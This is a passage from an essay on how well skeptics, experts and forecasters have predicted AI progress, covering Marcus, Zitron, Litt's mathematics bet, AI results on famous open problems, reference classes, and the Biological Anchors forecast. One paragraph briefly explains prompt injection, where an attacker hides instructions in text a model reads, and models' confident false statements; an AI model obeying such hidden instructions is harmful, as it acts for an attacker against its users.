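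In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, drew the opposite lesson from the lists, citing them as evidence that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E would soon lose many of its flaws.

Marcus replied that larger models did better on any given question but still had no model of the world, so he and his colleague Ernest Davis could always find new questions the models got wrong. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many.

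The bet would not have settled much, because testers can go on finding failures long after a model has become far more reliable. If they ask 300 new questions, they will find about 90 failures in a model that is wrong 30% of the time and about three in a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Even with the more reliable model, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Marcus was right that a fixed list is a poor test, since a model can pass it and still have the fault. A better test would draw fresh questions in the same way for each new model and compare the failure rates.

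In the post declining the bet, Alexander also argued from model size. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. The human brain may have the equivalent of 100 trillion, though Alexander himself called the comparison irresponsible. If a model 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasons badly, and one 1,000 times smaller reasons noticeably better, the remaining mistakes don't show whether the improvement will stop. Alexander put the odds that scaling would eventually be enough at close to 50-50.

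The argument over examples came from a disagreement about reasoning. Marcus thinks that a mistake no sensible adult would make shows that a system lacks some component. Alexander thinks reasoning develops gradually out of pattern matching, in people as well as machines. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is weak evidence, but a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so failing such questions doesn't prove that a component is missing.

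Later progress doesn't prove either man completely right, because developers changed the method by training models specifically to reason and giving them programs to run. Marcus has since praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for combining a language model with symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and code. Alexander had given only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without any further paradigm shift. A skeptic can therefore be right that one method won't be enough but wrong about what AI will soon do.

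Alexander did make one bet that could be settled. In June 2022 he bet a reader that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Generators at the time tended to attach details to the wrong object, and the reader doubted that larger models would fix this. Three months later Alexander prematurely announced that he had won, then withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures didn't match the descriptions closely enough. His forecast proved correct in 2025, near the end of the three years, when an OpenAI image generator met the terms.

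### An analysis of 2,218 claims

Marcus's lists are a small part of his writing. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the programmer davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts Marcus published since May 2022. The two models then judged the claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked against evidence. He did best on specific technical criticisms, such as security weaknesses. In the dataset, 57% of his 120 claims about hallucination, language models' tendency to state false things as fact, count as supported. He did worst with his claims that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was "hitting a wall." As davegoldblatt explained in the frontpage discussion, Marcus made more of these claims even as the evidence against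 them accumulated.

The dataset also marks 41% of Marcus's 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. Those claims are about markets, and the verdicts may be out of date. In early November, after markets fell by $2.5 trillion, he wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble might finally have popped.

So Marcus was more reliable about what was going wrong than about whether progress would stop. The percentages deserve less trust, because no person checked the verdicts. When a reader asked why the dataset marked a claim about self-driving cars as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that Claude had stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. ChatGPT instead compared 164 themes with documents from AI companies, which have an interest in how their products look. The two models' verdicts matched on the clearest groups of claims and differed on borderline ones. This agreement is weaker evidence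 than agreement between two independent judges, because both are language models that may make the same mistakes, and they were grading claims about language models.

Many of the claims were also too easy to get right. Another reader on frontpage pointed out that one "supported" claim was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Other claims described what systems did badly when Marcus wrote. Correct descriptions of present failures would raise his overall accuracy without providing evidence about his forecasts.

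### Zitron's claims that models had stopped improving

Marcus accepted that each model was better than the last, but Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster whom many AI skeptics cite, has repeatedly said that the models had hardly improved. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found that the ones that had resolved were generally wrong.

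Luu quotes Zitron as saying in December 2024 that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year," and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago." The first statement is about products, so Zitron may have meant their usefulness to customers, but in the second he said that the models themselves had "the same efficacy." The second statement covers almost exactly the period of the AI Digest survey, during which the best scores rose on all five benchmarks and more than doubled on Cybench. By mid-2026, according to Luu, Zitron had acknowledged limited improvement.

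Zitron also argued that two obstacles would stop AI progress. Both were real, but he assumed that nobody would find a way around them. In 2024 he argued that hallucination rates were as low as they would get, which would keep AI at its 2024 level. Luu answers that programmers could already get around many errors by running the model in a loop until its code compiled and passed its tests. The loop doesn't stop the model from hallucinating, but it catches the mistakes that a test can detect. Zitron also argued that developers would run out of data, but they have been able to generate new training material, for example by giving models problems with checkable answers.

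Luu is openly hostile to Zitron, calling much of his work nonsense, and he chose the predictions informally. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without requesting right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He then dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were bound to come true. Nobody else repeated the selection, and Luu expected his post to contain errors. He also rejected one widely shared "miss" because Zitron's wording had allowed for what happened. The review is too informal to establish a precise accuracy rate for Zitron, but readers can compare his dated statements about capabilities with test results without sharing Luu's opinion of him.

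### Litt's bet on mathematics

Mathematics used to be a favorite example of what language models couldn't do. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the models for failing to multiply numbers. By 2025 the models had improved enough that people were arguing instead about whether they could do original research.

In March of that year Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers as good as the best few published in 2025. Litt would judge the quality. He gave odds of 3 to 1, so he would lose three times as much as he could win. He would make money on average only if his chance of losing was below 25%.

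In February 2026 Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), which quotes him, describes him as generally seen as a skeptic who pushes back against hype. He had slowly revised his expectations over the preceding year. In an interview with Epoch AI, he treated Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what current models could do, but thought their mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, with surprising weaknesses alongside great strengths.

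By his own account, Litt underestimated how fast AI would progress, but he never claimed that success was impossible. He had allowed that he might be wrong, and he knew from the bet's terms what to watch for. He changed his mind months before results came out that he could not have dismissed.

### Research mathematics from May to December 2026

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists most of the year's best-known results. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, adds two from late July.

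| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for 80 years |
| July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with AI, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra |
| Late July | Mathematicians using AI disproved the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, open for about 30 years, and the Maxwell conjecture, open for 153 |
| August 1 | OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems |
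| September | OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down |
| October | OpenAI released results on 372 problems, and later refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on the difficulty of certain computations |
| November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a stronger Navier-Stokes result; Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers; OpenAI determined the matrix multiplication exponent, a measure of how hard it is to multiply large tables of numbers |

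In August a skeptic could have pointed to clear failures. A discussion at Understanding AI, another newsletter, noted that OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize Problems without success. AI had also solved only three of the 50 unsolved problems in Epoch AI's collection. Within about a month OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Problems, Navier-Stokes, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of them. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had put the chance of at least one such success by 2040 at 60%.

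Mathematicians were surprised too. One of the October results was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them. Tim Santens, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction." The full hypothesis was settled about six weeks later. Santens based his expectation on the history of human attempts, so experts can mistake past failures for a lasting limit when they judge a problem as well as when they judge a machine.

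Lists of successes can mislead in the other direction by leaving out failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it put the cost of each at less than $2,000, and Willison (2026) remarked that nobody knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. The October release included the number of problems tried. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. Of those 372, the model fully solved 63%, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. A skeptic could truthfully say that the model failed on more than nine problems in ten, even though it had done more in one release than anyone had thought possible a year earlier.

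The word "open" can also lead to exaggeration, because it may mean only that few people have looked at a problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had already been solved years earlier. Counts of solved problems are more informative when they cover problems that many people have tried to solve.

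The analysis by djbinder, published in early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. She counts 13 in 2026, all with AI. Both counts show a jump, though their totals differ because they use different lists.

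Litt's bet now looks lost more than three years before its deadline. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, far less than a mathematician's time. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). At least three of them are of the highest theoretical interest.

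It is still unclear whether Litt's standard for a great paper includes explaining the mathematics well. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and Pagel writes that no human has read it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expected some if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them.

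### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A mathematician can settle a conjecture by proving it or by finding a counterexample, a single case in which it is false. By the end of July, the AI results that had attracted the most attention were disproofs of the unit distance, Jacobian, Dinitz-Garg-Goemans and Maxwell conjectures. A post on X, quoted in the Tildes forum thread *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, described counterexamples to old conjectures as "becoming a meme." These disproofs made it easy to conclude that AI could find counterexamples but couldn't build a general proof.

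That was a more cautious version of the same inference, since it granted that AI could do research but placed the limit just beyond its successes so far. In October Leech and colleagues counted counterexamples for only 78 of the 372 problems, or 21%. djbinder tested the idea on the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

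Chance alone is unlikely to explain the earlier impression. If a fifth of important AI results were counterexamples, four in a row would happen about once in 625 times. The models may have become better at general proofs after July. Counterexamples are also often short and quick to check, so they spread faster and get more attention than proofs of 60 or 200 pages. Either way, the first few famous results were a poor guide to what AI couldn't do.

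### Failures that have lasted

Some failures have lasted, as skeptics predicted. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make elementary reasoning errors, and it did. He wrote of GPT-3 that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence," and models far more capable than GPT-3 still state falsehoods confidently. In March 2026, even one of his critics on frontpage called three of his complaints obviously true: language models hallucinate, they don't perfectly follow their developers' rules, and they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read.

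The October proofs also contained mistakes stated with confidence. OpenAI withdrew three within days and had to repair 14 others, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in work at this level.

There was good reason to predict that prompt injection would remain a problem, because it stems from how language models take in text. From GPT-3 to the models of 2026, they have received their instructions and the text they are working on in a single stream, and more training data doesn't separate the two. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to ignore suspicious instructions, but a determined attacker can look for wording that still works.

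Predictions that errors will continue are also much safer than predictions that a task will stay out of reach. One false statement confirms that models still hallucinate, whether they do so in 20% of answers or in 0.1%. In 2028 a chatbot will very probably still record a loan as income now and then. The company's owner needs to know whether it does so more often than an accountant would, and she can't learn that from the mistake the forecaster saw.

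## Choosing the wrong comparison

A forecaster can learn only a limited amount from one chatbot's mistakes, so she may also look at how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the outside view. She picks a reference class, or group of similar cases, finds out how often they succeeded or how long they took, and starts from that figure. Under the inside view, she works from the details of the case, such as what the system can do now and what its developers plan to add. The outside view can correct overconfident plans, but it depends on which class she chooses, and AI fits into several classes that lead to very different forecasts.

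### Kahneman's textbook

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls how he and a team set out in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

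Fox knew these facts when he made his own estimate, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as a general tendency. People treat their own problem as unique, base their forecast on a plan or scenario, and neglect the statistics of the past. Planners now use the outside view as a formal method, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces to work Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979.

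The figure from the reference class is only a starting point. In Kahneman's example, if all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city, but you would guess higher if you learned that her son is the center on his school's basketball team. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and says the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer only "if the reference class is properly chosen." Other textbook teams are an obvious class for a textbook team, but AI has no equally obvious one.

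### Three classes and three forecasts

Suppose the forecaster makes her question about company accounts more precise. She now asks whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will prepare small companies' yearly accounts so well that an accountant finds nothing to correct in at least nine cases out of ten.

She could start with earlier predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) counted 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed. She could treat these as 15 attempts with no successes and apply a standard rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a chance of success of 1/17, or about 6%.

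She could instead compare the system with ordinary technologies. Say she lists 20 earlier office products, such as spreadsheets and receipt scanners, at the stage when they worked but often made mistakes. If five of them became reliable enough within two years, her forecast is 25%. (These figures are invented.)

Her third option is to treat accounting as a task that AI does better with more computing power. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives an estimate, based on Epoch AI data, of 10.7-fold growth a year, or about 114-fold in two years. Suppose that 60% of AI-prepared accounts need corrections today, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute has cut that share to a third of its previous level. About 6% would then need corrections at the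 end of 2028, which is below the 10% limit. She puts the probability of meeting the limit at 75%, because the trend might break.

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier promises about AI | 0 of 15 came true | 6% |
| Ordinary office technologies | 5 of 20 became reliable in time | 25% |
| Quantities that grow with computing power | Errors fall to a third with each tenfold increase | 75% |

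Averaging the three would give 35%, but she has no reason to weight them equally. She should ask what caused the past outcomes and whether the same cause applies here. The 15 failed predictions were about human-level AI, which is much harder than bookkeeping. The office products didn't improve whenever someone trained a larger model. The class based on computing power is more closely connected to how AI improves, but it is sensitive to the growth rate. At 3.6-fold a year, the rate an influential 2020 forecast assumed, about 18% of the accounts would still need corrections and the answer would be no.

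Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a pattern by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test well, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. But they also point out that people who predict AI from computing power often fail to show that no new ideas will be needed. For example, faster chips will help AI do accounting only if its accounting keeps improving with computing power.

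Even "predictions about AI" can mean two reference classes with opposite errors. The predicted dates that had passed by 2012 were all too early, while most of the forecasting panels' clear misses since 2022 underestimated the speed of progress. A forecaster who sees what each class implies before choosing can pick the one that supports the conclusion she wants. She can guard against this by writing down the class, and her reason for choosing it, before working out what it implies.

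### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The most widely cited evidence about early AI promises comes from a database of 257 predictions from publications since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, compiled it. Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

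The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, but about a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 failed predictions had looked much the same when people made them. The data didn't support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

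Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The data had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

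Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who worked specifically on AGI now appear to have given early dates about twice as often as other AI researchers, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse." This doesn't show which group knew more, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. They also have more reason to publish a date, so a collection of published dates may make the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

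Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor forecasts doesn't depend on the mistaken comparison. Experts do best when they make similar judgments repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets almost no such feedback.

### What failed promises show

The failed promises are a good reason not to trust a confident date just because an expert gave it, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will arrive late. If people keep predicting an invention, failed predictions are bound to build up before it arrives, because every date that was too early has already passed. Some early promises, including Herbert Simon's about chess, came true decades late.

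Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and then hears a researcher predict that it will arrive in about 20 years. If researchers always predict this, whatever the evidence, she has learned nothing and should stay at 30%. She should go below 30% only if researchers are more likely to predict this when human-level AI is more than 20 years away than when it is closer.

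The journalist Dylan Matthews made a related mistake in 2015, when he wrote in Vox that speculative worries about AI were distracting the effective altruism movement. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He had treated arguments about AI as futurism, which he thought frivolous because it requires several leaps of imagination. He had also assumed that mainstream institutions would notice if something so important were coming. Many futurist arguments are bad, but he still needed to examine the ones about AI.

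A long record of failure can also stop being relevant when the people or tools change. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs new insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis, then 153 years old, as an example of the second kind and took its age as weak evidence that a solution probably wasn't close. Pagel reports that Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026. If we assume that an observer is equally likely to come across a problem at any point in its life, the chance in 2012 of a solution within 14 years was 14/(153 + 14), or about 8%. An 8% event is not very surprising, but the estimate also assumes that future attempts would resemble past ones, and until recently all the attempts had been human.

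### Why superforecasters trailed experts on AI

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the actual AI results much lower probabilities than experts did. They may have habitually expected little change, or not known how fast AI was improving.

Expecting little change usually works well in forecasting. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change may also have helped superforecasters on the questions that earned them their reputation.

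The forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they expected too little of AI. The table compares median forecasts for 2024 with the results for green hydrogen, which producers make with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
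|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' figure for carbon capture was about 32 times too high, so they weren't simply assuming that new technologies disappoint. But they expected less progress than the experts did on AI and on both climate questions, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate and less accurate on AI. They may have had a milder habit of discounting whatever change the experts expected.

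Superforecasters' unfamiliarity with AI probably mattered too. By the spring of 2026, after more than three years of highly visible progress, they expected slightly faster progress than experts did. That is what we would see if they had lacked information in 2022. But months of exchanging arguments with experts in the tournament hadn't closed the gap, although participants may have spent more of that time on extinction than on benchmarks. Knowing the field wasn't enough to forecast well either, since experts also gave AI less than a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold in 2025. A better test would be to show past benchmark scores to a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters before they forecast.

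### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

Even a well-informed forecaster had little trend to follow for the Olympiad. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, looked for an event they would forecast differently. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

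Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any of four years, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano had started lower, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thought the hardest problems would be very difficult for machines, and gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of the four years. But gold sometimes requires solving only four of the six problems, and any of the four years might have an easy set. Yudkowsky had spent less time on his estimate. He thought the future was hard to predict, so he gave a surprise a higher probability.

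In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted the result. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor, because both men had expected that outcome. Both forecasts did worse than a coin toss, with Brier scores of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky.

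Odds of 2 to 1 may still overstate the evidence, because the problems happened to suit the AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 25 or less, and AI had already solved harder ones. Both systems failed the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. If there had been a second hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold and Christiano might have won.

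Christiano had written beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it had little bearing on whether trends are a good guide, because there was almost no trend to extend. But he thought a gold medal would be important evidence about AI itself, and expected it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. After the result, one commenter had "lost track" of the original disagreement.

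### AI as a normal technology

The choice of class matters even more for forecasts about society. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which inventions accumulated over decades or centuries (Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). The most influential recent version of this comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but slowly.

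Their argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organizations and laws then adapt. Each later stage has its own speed limit, which better models can't remove. A hospital, for example, must still change its procedures and satisfy regulators. The effects will therefore be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor told readers of their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that neither the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the argument.

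Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence for slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the predictions for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly weren't.

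The figure for reasoning models can also support the opposite view. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to reason at length. Users didn't need years to learn a new habit, because a change to the product removed the obstacle. Some other barriers to adoption may be as easy to remove, though rules on medical liability probably aren't.

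*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they claim only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. But this weaker claim justifies less confidence in forecasts. Effects that have been gradual so far could stay gradual, or they could change suddenly once AI can do most of a job without help.

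The most important disagreement is over whether AI needs the outside world to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that in *AI 2027* superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchange between research and practical use. If AI systems can speed up AI research inside one company, the slow pace of hospitals and law firms won't hold back capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near such self-improvement and that outside bottlenecks would still limit it, but they acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that models can finish a week's software work.

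The comparison with electricity also works better for the economy than for misuse. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labor market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), because growth was ordinary and unemployment was below 5%. But they say he thinks the dangers of AI are abnormal, because even developers can't foresee what their models will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case against drastic government controls therefore depends on how well society can defend itself, which the slow spread of electricity doesn't show.

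Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so the right comparison is with trained teams that have simple software. Researchers can settle this disagreement by measuring results, but not by studying the history of electricity.

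The forecaster with the question about accounts should therefore keep ability and adoption separate. The slow spread of earlier office software is good evidence about how many companies will trust AI with their accounts by 2028, but weaker evidence about whether any system will be able to prepare them.

### Uncertainty and the slow forecast

Even if every comparison has flaws and nobody knows what will happen, it doesn't follow that little will change. Astral Codex Ten calls assuming otherwise the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. It criticizes people who found flaws in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put AGI around the 2050s, and concluded that they needn't worry. The forecast did have a serious flaw, but correcting it makes the predicted date about two decades earlier.

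Doubt about a forecast should usually widen the range of dates in both directions. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability that AI will first meet the standard for company accounts evenly over the five years from 2034 to 2038. Another spreads hers evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. Both have a middle estimate in 2036. But the second forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will meet the standard by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance that it will take until after 2040, both of which the first rules out.

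Armstrong and Sotala recommended being much less certain about any date for human-level AI. Skeptics misuse that advice when they treat it as a reason to expect AI later, as do optimists when they mention only the chance that AI will come sooner.

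## Getting the rate of progress wrong

A forecaster who expects AI to get better at accounting as computing power grows still has to estimate how fast computing power will grow. A small error in the yearly rate becomes a large one over ten years. She could also have the right rate but misjudge how much growth it will produce. Psychologists have studied this second mistake since the 1970s, but the best-documented error in AI forecasting came from using the wrong rate.

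### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on how well people anticipate such growth. They asked people to continue, by intuition, a series of the form

y = e^(bx)

where *x* counts the periods and *b* sets the speed. People continued the series as if the speed were β times *b*, and according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2. They were using less than a fifth of the true exponent. A quantity that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold, but someone who uses a fifth of the exponent expects it to grow only fourfold.

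How much people underestimate exponential growth depends on how it is presented. In an experiment described in *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases an infectious disease would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. The right answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in a group told that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 in a group told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated growth most on charts with an ordinary scale and came much closer on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line.

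The bias also affects decisions about money. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports an experiment in which most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line, so they badly underestimated what they would have at retirement. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked the bias to household borrowing and saving in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009).

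This crude form of the bias probably doesn't affect many trained forecasters, who work with doubling times, logarithmic charts and spreadsheets. People make the smallest errors under these conditions. But Cordes, Foltice and Langer caution in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a pocket calculator can fix people's arithmetic but not a general misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

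However well trained they are, forecasters may also underestimate exponential growth because they expect it to slow. Experience gives them some reason to, since exponential growth outside the laboratory usually levels off eventually. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% time horizon to double slightly more than once by December, and it has probably doubled more than twice. That forecast implied about half of the true exponent, much better than the fifth that Wagenaar and Sagaria found. The panelists surely knew how to multiply, so they more likely expected a slowdown that didn't come.

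### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI, known as Biological Anchors, shows how a careful forecaster can do all the multiplication correctly and still get the rate of progress wrong. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew the figure for AGI, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One was based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and another on all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She combined the anchors into a weighted average.

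She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing, and worked out when it would reach the amount needed. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, covering that distance takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared a later model of the same kind with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and found that actual growth was about 10.7-fold a year. Researchers had made algorithms three times as efficient each year, a gain of 200%, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of about 30%. Her estimates of company spending and the falling price of computation were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs.

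The total of 3.6 and the 30% imply that she expected computing power itself to grow about 2.8-fold a year, so each assumption can be corrected separately.

| Assumptions | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's in 2020 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Only computing power corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
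| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

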